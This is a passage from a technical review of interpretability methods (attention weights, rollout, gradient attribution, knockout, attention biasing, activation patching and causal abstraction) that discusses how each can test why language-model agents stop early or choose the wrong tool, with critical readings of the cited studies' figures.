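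"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. Fixing every attention weight at the same value barely changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, on a news task (from 0.964 to 0.960), but lowered it from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. Where equal weights work just as well, finding that shuffling the weights doesn't change predictions shows little about attention in general.

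Next they trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere, with some success. One such model matched the original's score on the diabetes dataset although its attention weights differed substantially. But when they gave these adversarial weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation, it scored lower than with the original weights on three of the four datasets and tied on the other. On diabetes, it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the adversarial ones and 0.404 with equal weights.

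That result shows that trained attention weights are not arbitrary. They contain information about which words matter for the task, and another model can use that information. The result does not show that the original model chose its label because of those words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter caution against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

### What carries over to transformers

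The numbers from 2019 do not transfer to agents, because much of the weak correlation between attention weights and gradients came from the recurrent encoder. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a layer that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suggest that this is because training a recurrent network to classify texts does not require the state at each word's position to keep information about that word. One of their remedies was to add the original word vector back to the state, which is similar to what a transformer's residual stream does.

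A transformer still mixes information across positions in every attention layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared each token's attention weight with how much the prediction changed when they blanked out that token. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.29 in the last, and in the examples they plotted, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer. So reading a contextualised position as if it were a word is a problem in transformers too.

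The test with equal weights is also still useful, but an agent study needs a different outcome measure. Serrano and Smith warn that label changes are too coarse a measure for tasks with many possible outputs, where almost any disturbance might change the result. For a stopping decision, an analyst could measure the difference between the model's scores for a closing message and a tool call.

### Different weights, same output

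Brunner and colleagues objected on mathematical grounds to reading attention weights as explanations. Suppose a head reads three tokens whose transformed value vectors have one component each, equal to 1, 0 and −1. The head outputs 0 with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and also with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so nobody could work out from the output which weights it had used.

For $n$ tokens, stack the vectors $f_j$ as the rows of a matrix $T$, so that a row of weights $a$ produces the output $aT$. A change $\delta$ in the weights leaves the output alone if

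$$\delta T = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, the length of the value vectors, so there are at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions for such a change. With 10,000 tokens and value vectors of length 128, there are at least 9,871 directions. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives a valid set of weights.

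*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that this proof ignores how a head produces its weights. A head computes them from query and key vectors of limited dimension, so it may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights. How far the output determines the weights therefore depends strongly on the dimension of the key vectors.

Rerunning the model on a saved run recovers the attention weights it computed, so an analyst does not need to infer them from the output. The difficulty is in comparing two patterns, because different weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head's weight on the goal falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the difference goes to a later restatement of the goal with the same value vector. A plot would show attention to the goal falling by more than half, but the head's output would not change.

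Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the attention weights that $T$ maps to zero. In BERT's middle layers, this eliminated the peak of attention on separator tokens, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding from vector lengths. However, effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the three-token example, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.485, 0 and −0.485.

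In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) regard this as a serious defect because people cannot easily interpret a negative share. They also argue that an explanation of the form "with different weights, the prediction would have been different" requires the output to determine the weights. Their "efficient attention" uses a projection that keeps the sum of the weights at 1, and they claim to prove that these weights are never negative. The same example contradicts this claim, since their projection gives weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

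In the experiments, substituting the projected weights left predictions almost unchanged, as the algebra guarantees when the head's output stays the same. The experiments used the recurrent classifiers from the 2019 dispute, so they do not test the method in a transformer. Even a unique set of weights would describe only one head's output, which later layers might not use.

### Three ways to correct the weights

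The simplest correction replaces each weight with the length of the token's contribution, $\lVert A_{ij} f_j \rVert$. This gives a low score to a token with weight 0.9 whose vector $f_j$ has length 0.1, but it ignores direction. Two tokens that contribute vectors of length 0.5 in opposite directions both score highly, even though their contributions cancel. The measure also covers only the head's output, so it does not show whether later layers use the contribution or which tokens originally supplied it.

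Attention rollout tries to trace information back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads in each layer, mix the result equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

Each entry of $R$ sums the contributions of every path from one input token to one final position. Suppose that in a two-layer model the newest token gives a reasoning token a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and that reasoning token gives the goal a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. After both weights are halved, this path contributes $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$ to the goal's score.

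In the verb experiment, rollout raised the final-layer correlation with the effect of blanking out tokens from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain was negligible in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that Abnar and Zuidema tested on sentiment, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. They also warn that in models with a causal mask, rollout is biased towards early tokens because more positions can attend to them. An agent's goal is usually near the start, so it could score highly for that reason alone.

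Rollout assumes that half of every vector comes from the residual stream, and it leaves out value vectors and feed-forward layers. It also ignores the output, so it would give the same map for why the model wrote a closing message as for why it nearly called a tool at the same position. *AtMan* (2023) tests rollout on a generative model by measuring how well it highlights the relevant text in a question-answering dataset. Rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that alters attention to each token and observes the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for propagation within rollout's calculation, not for what happens to the model's internal vectors.

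Gradient-weighted attention does take the output into account. For a chosen output score $y$, it multiplies each weight by the slope of $y$ with respect to that weight:

$$g_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

This approximates how much $y$ would fall if the weight dropped to zero and everything else responded linearly. Unlike a raw weight, $g_{ij}$ can be negative, which matters because a head may attend strongly to text that counts against the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often explanations get this sign wrong. For each method, they removed the input with the largest score and recorded whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score implied.

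Raw attention had the wrong sign in 31% of cases on business reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. The corresponding error rates for gradient-weighted attention were 2%, 3% and 6%. Weighting by the length of the value vector did about as badly as raw attention, since a length is never negative. The gradient method made more errors in transformers than in simpler models. The test examined only the highest-scoring input in each case.

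A slope describes the effect of small changes, so it can miss redundancy. Suppose the task description and the agent's own notes both state that two tests still fail, and either statement is enough to keep the agent working. The slope for each may be close to zero, even though removing both would make the agent stop. Gradient weighting therefore only estimates an effect, and researchers still need to test it directly by changing the attention or the text and measuring what the model does.

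### Attention to helpful, harmful and random plans

*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) has an unusually good design for separating attention from usefulness. The study concerns LLaDA, a diffusion language model that starts with an answer made entirely of mask tokens and fills them in over many steps. Every position can attend to every other, including later ones. St Sauver had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem and added it to LLaDA's prompt. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 75.6% to 87.2%.

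St Sauver then recorded attention on 10 of the problems, at 17 steps and in 9 layers. At the first step, 42.6% of the attention from the answer positions went to the plan, which made up 24.0% of the sequence. That is about 1.8 times what the plan would receive if attention were spread evenly. By the last step, the plan's share of attention had fallen to 25.2%. St Sauver takes this as direct confirmation that the model uses the plan as a scaffold while the answer is still blank.

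The study's control conditions undermine that reading. St Sauver repeated the measurement with plans from a much weaker model, which lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, with plans that proposed a wrong strategy, which lowered it by about 16, and with random tokens, which raised it by 2.6. All four conditions drew more than an even share of attention at the start, with the largest excess for the Sonnet plans and the smallest for the random tokens. The excess therefore followed how coherent the text was rather than whether it helped.

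One likely reason, which may explain much of the plan's excess attention, is that the answer positions had little other text to attend to. At the first step, the masked answer made up 55% of the sequence but drew only 26.8% of the attention. That leaves 30.6% for the rest of the prompt, which made up about 21% of the sequence, so it also drew about 1.5 times its even share.

Changing the content of the plans gave good evidence that they affected the answers. Plans with the right strategy but altered numbers lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, while plans with a wrong strategy lowered it by 16.3 in the same set of tests. LLaDA evidently followed the strategy and did its own arithmetic. St Sauver never altered the attention itself, so the experiment does not show whether the raised weights at the first step produced that effect. An average over a layer can also hide a few specialised heads,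 so similar behaviour across layers does not rule them out, contrary to the paper's claim.

An agent study could repeat the comparison by giving the agent its real goal, a misleading goal or irrelevant text of the same length in the same place. If all three received similar attention, the weight on that segment would not measure how much the text helped. The diffusion results do not predict the outcome for an agent, because an agent's causal mask and growing context change how attention is divided.

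### What attention weights can establish

Attention weights do limit how much a token can contribute directly to a head's output. The contribution is a vector no longer than the token's weight times the length of its value vector. If the goal tokens have a combined weight of 0.001 and no value vector longer than 5, their direct contribution has a length of at most 0.005. An analyst can then rule out a substantial direct contribution from the goal through that head at that position, unless later layers greatly amplify small signals. If a mask hides the goal completely, the direct contribution is exactly zero. In both cases, information about the goal may still arrive through intermediate positions or other heads.

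Attention weights can also help researchers choose which heads to test. A model with 1,024 heads has far too many combinations of heads to test them all. If eight heads consistently shift their attention away from an unmet requirement just before an agent stops, they are sensible candidates for a causal test. This search may miss heads whose weights stay constant while their value vectors change.

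Attention can predict outcomes without explaining them. Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, though the difference was often small. Chen measured a signal before the model named a tool. A monitor could use a similar signal to flag doubtful tool calls for review, if it adds information beyond the model's own token probabilities.

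## Causal tests and what each can show

In a causal test, researchers change the text, or something inside the network, and compare the output with and without the change. For an agent that may be about to stop, the examples below measure the output as the difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities:

$$Y = \text{logit}(\text{closing message}) - \text{logit}(\text{tool call})$$

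Each logit is for the first token of that kind of reply, so the agent favours stopping when $Y$ is positive. If an intervention lowers $Y$ from 1.5 to 0.9, the agent will still usually stop, so a count of stopped runs could miss the change. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend logit differences over probabilities, which can hide components that work against the right answer.

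### Changing the text

An analyst can edit a passage, rerun the model and compute the change in $Y$. If deleting the goal raises $Y$, the goal affects the choice to stop, directly or indirectly, unless the rise is a side effect of the deletion. Deleting text also shortens the context and shifts the position of every later token, and either could change $Y$.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, a study of whether models follow code or misleading comments and names. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In each set, the code and its description agreed in one program, and the researchers altered the description in another (such as "even" to "odd") and the code in the third. Each altered program differed from the original in one or two places, and the changed passages had the same number of tokens in all four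 models tested, so a difference in output could not come from length or position.

Resampling replaces hand-made edits with text from the model itself. Suppose an agent writes "two tests still fail" in its reasoning. The analyst generates 50 continuations from just before that sentence and 50 from just after it, then compares how often the agent stops in each set. The difference estimates how the sentence affects stopping, compared with what the model would otherwise have written. The estimate will be too small if most of the continuations from before the sentence state the same fact in other words, so the analyst has to check for that.

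Neither method shows which heads read the passage, or whether any head reads it at the moment of the decision.

### Blocking attention to a segment

Attention knockout leaves the text in place but stops chosen positions from attending to it. Setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax makes those attention weights zero. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) uses this technique to block attention from the answer options in multiple-choice questions to the passage. Average accuracy over 21 models dropped from 69.26% to 42.46%, so much of the models' accuracy with that prompt layout depended on direct attention from the options to the passage.

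*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a finer measure. It blocks one region of the prompt at a time, in windows of five layers, and computes the change in the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens:

$$\Delta = \bar\ell_{\text{masked}} - \bar\ell_{\text{unmasked}}$$

A negative value means the region supported the answer, and a positive value means it competed with the answer. The results depended on the prompt and the layers chosen, so a knockout in one window of layers is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

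The block also stops only direct reading. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocks the final token's attention to the question in models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. The models can still use the question, because tokens between it and the answer have already copied some of its content in early layers. If blocking an agent's attention to its goal leaves $Y$ unchanged, the result shows only that $Y$ does not require reading the goal directly. Blocking all later tokens' attention to the goal would also prevent this copying, but *Ask Twice, Look Twice* found that the broader block behaved less cleanly.

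*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out that a knockout always raises attention to something else. If the blocked segment had 40% of a head's attention, every other weight in that row grows by two thirds. The paper's study of heads that connect a cultural identity with an associated item therefore includes two controls. One blocks attention from a different, unassociated identity to the item, and the other repeats the original block on 100 random sets of heads from the same layers. For a knockout of an agent's goal, a good control would be to block an unrelated passage that receives about the same attention.

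Some variants disturb the model less. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) restricts heads to attending only to the first token and the current one. Since the first token is usually an attention sink, this resembles what a head does when it has nothing to retrieve.

Researchers should also report the errors an intervention introduces. *Back to the Question* (2026), which blocks attention to distracting images, reports both the share of wrong answers corrected and the share of correct answers made wrong. Almost any disturbance will correct a few answers by chance, so the first figure means little without the second.

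### Adding a bias, and why the dose matters

Attention bias is a gentler intervention, at least in small doses. The researcher adds a number $d$ to the attention scores of a segment, which multiplies the odds of attending to it by $e^d$. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to strengthen instructions. If the segment's original weight is $w$, and nothing else in the head's input changes, the new weight is

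$$w' = \frac{w\,e^{d}}{1 - w + w\,e^{d}}$$

Boosting a segment with an attention weight of 0.01 raises that weight to about 0.07 at $d=2$, 0.36 at $d=4$ and 0.97 at $d=8$. If an agent keeps working after the goal is boosted at $d=8$, the result shows that attention can change the agent's behaviour. It does not show that attention normally does so, because the head may never give the goal 97% of its weight in an ordinary run.

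A better dose comes from the runs themselves. Suppose a head gives the goal a weight of 0.01 just before the agent stops and 0.03 at similar points where it continues. Closing that gap takes a bias of

$$d = \ln\frac{0.03}{0.97} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 1.1$$

If this dose changes the stopping rate, the natural difference in attention could account for some of the early stops. If the rate changes only at $d=8$, something else probably causes them. The analyst should measure the attention weights again after adding the bias, because a change in early layers alters the queries and keys in later ones.

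*Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) measures how far biases of different strengths shift a car's planned path. The median shift was below 1 cm at a bias of 0.5, and the mean reached about 17 cm at a bias of 4. At every strength, every biased path moved further than every unbiased one, which gives the maximum value of Cliff's delta, a standard measure of effect size. But the unbiased paths did not move, so even tiny shifts in the biased paths would have given the same value. The paper notes that delta here measures whether an effect is detectable, not how large it is.

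### Swapping attention patterns and removing heads

A head's output depends on where it reads and on what it finds there. To separate the two, a researcher can combine the attention weights from run B with the transformed value vectors from run A:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(B)}_{ij} f^{(A)}_j$$

If agent A was about to stop and agent B was not, a drop in $Y$ shows that the difference in where this head reads contributes to the difference between the agents. The opposite swap tests the contribution of the content it reads. This method partly addresses Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about hand-made weights, because the model computed these weights itself, though for another text. The two texts must match token for token, because otherwise weight that belonged to an error message in one run may fall on a bracket in the other.

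Removing a head tests whether its output is needed, and the effect is measured as $Y$ with the head minus $Y$ without it. The researcher has to replace the head's output with something, and Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that studies have used noise, zeros and other values without agreeing on a best practice. The choice can determine the result. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector in every context, and later layers depend on that constant. Replacing its output with zeros may ruin the model's answers even if the head carries no information about the goal. Replacing it with its average over many texts would keep the constant and remove only what varies. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zeros in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, but generally prefer activations from a carefully chosen comparison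 prompt.

### Activation patching: necessity, sufficiency and mediation

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in the fact of interest, conventionally called clean and corrupted. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. The first records the model's activations on the clean prompt, the second records its output on the corrupted prompt, and the third repeats the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by its clean version. The normalised effect is

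$$\frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, the clean prompt might end with a result in which two tests failed, and the corrupted prompt with one in which all tests passed. If $Y$ is −2 for the clean prompt, 3 for the corrupted one and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored 40% of the difference.

Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that context. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give very different results. If either of two heads is enough to keep an agent working, noising one of them has no effect, while denoising either restores the behaviour. If the agent needs both heads, noising either one makes it stop,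 while denoising just one has no effect.

A component mediates the effect of a change in the text if the change affects the output by changing that component. A component can be necessary without mediating the effect. For example, a head that formats tool calls might be necessary for every call, so that removing it makes the agent stop. But if its output is the same whether the tests pass or fail, it doesn't mediate the effect of the test results. Patching its output between a prompt with passing tests and one with failing tests would correctly leave $Y$ unchanged.

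A successful patch shows that the patched activation carries information that affects the output, but not that the patched component computed it. An activation in layer 20, for example, contains what earlier layers computed and passed on. Abdelsalam and colleagues patched the residual stream in both directions between their matched programs. The patches that changed the predicted output were at the altered words in early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in middle layers, and near the end of the prompt in late layers. These results trace where the relevant information was at each stage. They describe these sites as sufficient to shift the output and do not claim a full account of the computation. This kind of matching becomes much harder over many turns because the paired runs diverge.

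Path patching tests one connection between components instead of a whole component. The researcher changes what one component sends to one receiver, leaves its other outputs alone, and again records the change in $Y$. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this can show whether head A affects the output only through head B or affects it directly while B strengthens or weakens the effect, a distinction that ordinary patching does not make. The main difficulty is the number of connections. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about half a million pairs of heads in different layers, and testing only a few pairs can miss a route through a third component.

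Steering adds a direction to the residual stream instead of copying an activation. A common choice is the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The analyst increases $\alpha$ and records $Y$. A change in $Y$ shows that the direction can control the behaviour at that strength. If the two groups also differ in length or tone, the direction includes those differences. Strength matters here too, because $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by the usual distance between the groups and $\alpha = 5$ moves it five times as far.

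### A worked case: models that choose the wrong tool

Chen's *Looking Is Not Picking*, the source of the tool-attention measurements above, also uses several of these interventions to investigate why models choose the wrong tool. Three models each attempted 300 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. Chen computed the log probability of each tool's name and counted the highest as the model's choice. By this measure, the models made 198 errors in 900 attempts. At the last token of the prompt, before any choice, the correct tool received the most attention in 80% of these errors, against 21% expected by chance. It received less attention than the chosen tool in only 10%. The models had therefore not overlooked the correct tool in most of these errors, at least when attention is averaged over heads.

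Chen then tried to repair the errors:

| Intervention | Errors repaired | Correct choices broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Attention bias of 8 on the correct tool | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Steering vector towards the correct tool | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |
| Bias on the output score of its name | 59.1% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Attention bias on its description only | 43.9% | 38.7% | 57.4% |
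| Correct tool listed first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| Correct tool listed twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |

Chen reports that prompt edits repaired at most 23%. The paper concludes that the models fail at the "readout", the late step that turns internal information into a choice. Its reason is that interventions at that step work and changes to the prompt do not.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because the successful interventions all push the model towards an answer the researcher already knows. The bias on the output score does this most directly, much like raising the score of an end-of-think token to make a model stop reasoning. Listing the correct tool first or twice only makes it more prominent. Telling the model in the prompt to use that tool would probably have fixed most errors too, but this wouldn't show that the original prompt caused them.

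On synthetic tasks with four models, raising the bias on the correct tool from −12 to 12 increased its probability from 0.18 to 0.90. In the distractor control, boosting a wrong tool reduced the correct tool's probability to 0.02. This shows that not every strong disturbance helps. It also shows that the bias can make a model choose a tool whether or not the tool suits the task. The same boost could therefore repair an error that began with a misreading of the user's request.

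Boosting only the tool's description, without its name, tests whether the model is simply copying the name from the boosted text. This still corrected 87 of the 198 errors, so copying is not the whole explanation. But it also made about 272 of the 702 correct choices wrong, and the net benefit disappeared.

In the layer control, Chen applied the bias to one quarter of the layers at a time in two models. Boosting the deepest quarter raised the success rate from 81.7% to 99.2%, while boosting all layers raised it only to 84.2%. Boosting either of the first two quarters lowered the correct tool's probability. These results show where the bias is effective, but they don't fully separate a late decision from late copying, since a name copied in the last layers has the shortest route to the output. Repeating the layer test on descriptions alone would help separate the two.

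The intervention was also very strong. A bias of 8 would raise a tool definition's share of a head's attention from 5% to more than 99%. Chen chose that value because it worked best when scoring names. When the models wrote their own calls, the same bias reduced the share of correct names from 92.9% to 20%. A bias of 2 corrected 67% of the naming errors and made 4% of the correct names wrong, but accuracy rose only to about 94% because there were so few errors to begin with.

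Chen gives one more argument for a shared bottleneck, which is that the attention bias and the steering vector repaired largely the same errors. The number of errors that both repaired, divided by the number that at least one repaired, was 0.865. However, two unrelated methods that each repair 90.9% of errors would be expected to score

$$\frac{0.909^2}{1 - (1-0.909)^2} \approx 0.83$$

The observed overlap is barely higher. Chen acknowledges that part of it is mechanical, because both methods point to the correct tool.

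Manipulating attention answers only part of the objection that "attention is not explanation", although the paper also states that the objection "does not apply because we manipulate it". Jain and Wallace had found that very different weights could leave a prediction unchanged, and Chen shows that changing the weights on a tool can change the model's choice. But Jain and Wallace objected to using the weights from an ordinary run to explain that run's output. That objection still applies, because when the model chose the wrong tool in Chen's experiments, the unmodified weights usually favoured the correct one. A more relevant experiment would measure how the attention margin differs between successes and errors, add just enough bias to close that gap, and count how many errors disappear.

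Chen found a practical use for the unaltered attention weights. When a model was unsure which tool to use, a selector replaced its choice with whichever of its top three candidates had received the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% without access to the correct answer, which is good evidence that attention can predict the right tool even when the model doesn't choose it.

Chen lists several limits. The repair changes which function the model names but not the arguments it supplies. With a bias of 2, the share of fully correct calls fell from 63% to 59%. The selector lowered accuracy by 27 points in a multi-step test that kept the model on the correct path instead of letting it act as a full agent. The method requires access to the model's internals and software that accepts a custom attention mask. Phi-3.5 gave identical responses at every dose because its code ignored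 the mask. An analyst who did not check for this could mistake the software fault for evidence that attention has no effect.

### Compensation by other components

Removing a component can make it look unimportant because other components compensate for the loss. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they restored about 70% of what was lost. At that rate, a head that normally adds 1.0 to a logit would appear to add only 0.3.

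*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared two causal tests in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a much-studied task. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". One head in its tenth layer copies the correct name. Restoring that head's clean activation in a corrupted run raised the correct name's score relative to the wrong name's by 2.575. Corrupting the head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.294. Of the model's 144 heads, this one ranked first in importance on the first test and twelfth on the second.

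The difference is an interaction effect. Write $Y(a, C(a'))$ for the output on clean prompt $a$ when component $C$ has its activation from corrupted prompt $a'$. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(a) - Y(a, C(a'))}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(a', C(a)) - Y(a')}_{\text{denoising}} + \text{interaction}$$

This head's interaction was −2.281, which means its contribution mattered much less when the rest of the network was also running on the clean prompt. Researchers can measure this interaction with little compute by patching in both directions.

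Testing heads in groups can expose backups that single tests miss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup head had an effect of 0.05 by itself and 0.31 after they corrupted the heads that normally copy the name. Corrupting more heads can also have a smaller effect. Corrupting the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the score by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. This is because the other 118 heads favour the correct name when those 26 are intact and the wrong name when those 26 are corrupted.

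### Dependence on the comparison prompt

Patching finds components that respond to the difference between two prompts. If an agent's clean and corrupted prompts contain the same goal but different test results, heads that read only the goal will have the same activations in both, so patching them will have no effect even if they influence the agent's behavior. Testing for the goal's influence requires prompts with different goals.

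How the prompt is corrupted also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2. The rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. When it used three different names, none repeated, the correlation was 0.509, and in a larger version of GPT-2 it was 0.15. One head that helps detect a repeated name ranked second under noising with the three-name prompt, but would have ranked outside the top 26 with the swapped prompt. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so it is a poor test of whether the head detects repetition.

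Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes when looking for candidate components and using a wide variety of prompts when confirming an explanation. For an agent, those prompts should cover different tasks and different ways a task can be unfinished, because results from failed unit tests alone would only support a claim about that case.

### States that ordinary inputs never produce

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real text would cause. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. Zhang and Nanda found that on a factual-recall task, adding noise produced peaks in the patching results two to five times as high as swapping in a similar word did. In the task with John and Mary, noise also made one first-layer head look harmful, although earlier work had shown that it helps. The head normally attends from the second "John" to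 the first, and the noise largely destroyed that pattern.

Patching real activations reduces the problem of unusual activations but does not remove it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which normal activations lie within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from its centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the unusual activation produces the expected output through a route that the model never otherwise uses.

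Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such false successes. They added hidden routes to four language models that none of the test prompts activated, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on a hidden route. Checking how far the patched activation was from normal ones did not help, and on a pronoun task it did worse than chance in every model. A check that restricted each neuron in later layers to its normal range, then measured how much of the effect disappeared, worked better.

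In the unmodified models, that check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but the check detected at most 2.6% of false successes when the hidden routes used unusual combinations of individually normal values. It also doesn't cover routes through attention, so it offers little reassurance about a large attention bias.

### Errors in gradient approximations

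Exact patching requires a separate run for each component and pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, using the slope of the output. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, then

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a Y \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta \approx \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimate, $\Delta$ is the true effect and $H$ describes how the slope itself changes. For instance, if $Y = a + 2a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1, the true effect is 3 but the slope at 0 predicts 1. The second-order term supplies the missing 2.

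Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from the network's response after the patched component. In GPT-2, a head that ranked seventh by exact patching ranked 27th by the estimate, so an analyst who tested only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have missed it.

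Adding the second-order term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, the patch was too large for the approximation and the error rose from 22% to 47%, though splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%. On factual recall, the error stayed above 30% in every model even with this refinement. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term relative to the first estimate:

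$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

In one model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of those estimates were not that far off. Gradients are therefore useful for deciding what to test if the analyst runs exact patching on both the leading candidates and the unreliable cases.

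### Testing a whole explanation

Most of these tests examine one component or connection at a time, so they can confirm several parts of an explanation that is still incomplete. Causal scrubbing tests the explanation as a whole. The analyst states what information each component uses, then replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The analyst then measures what share of the original behaviour remains.

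Suppose the explanation is that two heads detect whether a test has failed and that nothing else affects stopping. The analyst replaces those heads' activations with ones from another run with a failed test, and replaces all other activations with ones from unrelated runs. If the agent no longer distinguishes finished from unfinished work, the explanation is incomplete. Passing this check is weaker evidence when the explanation is vague. For example, an explanation in which every detail matters cannot fail, because it allows no replacements.

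Causal abstraction asks whether a network behaves like a simpler program. For an agent, the program might be "continue if a test has failed or the documentation is missing". The analyst looks for a part of the activation that represents each variable, then swaps one variable between runs. Grant and colleagues describe a method called distributed alignment search, which learns a matrix $W$ that separates the variables:

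$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,W h^{\text{target}} + D\,W h^{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here $D$ selects the coordinates for one variable, so the model gets that variable from the source run and everything else from the target run. The score is the share of swaps after which the model does what the program predicts.

These predictions can be more demanding than "this direction makes the agent stop". For example, if a test has failed and the documentation is missing, changing the test variable to "passed" should leave the agent working, because it still has to write the documentation. A direction that only pushed the agent towards stopping would make it stop too early.

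Because the search optimises for success, it can also find a route the model doesn't normally use. In the models whose hidden routes could be revealed by individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task went through those routes. Liu and Chen also ran a version of the search in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, after excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. On a grammar task, about 30% of its successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. Ordinary patches at the same position produced no such cases, so it is sensible to compare a learned swap with an ordinary patch before treating a high score as evidence about the model's own mechanism.

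## Testing whether a model plans in segments

The claim that a model plans one segment at a time requires evidence that the model contains information about a later segment before writing it, that the model uses this information, and that the information covers the whole segment rather than just the next few tokens.

Information about later text is easy to find in a model, but it is weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. The paper therefore defines planning by two effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write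 words that lead up to the later word. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next either way, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

Testing whether a model plans whole segments or a fixed number of tokens ahead requires segments of different lengths. Suppose a model writes some reasoning steps of 10 tokens and others of 40. If it plans whole steps, its state at the start of a step should carry information about the last words of that step, whether the step is short or long, and much less about the following step. If it plans about 10 tokens ahead, its state at the start of a long step should carry information about only the first part of that step.

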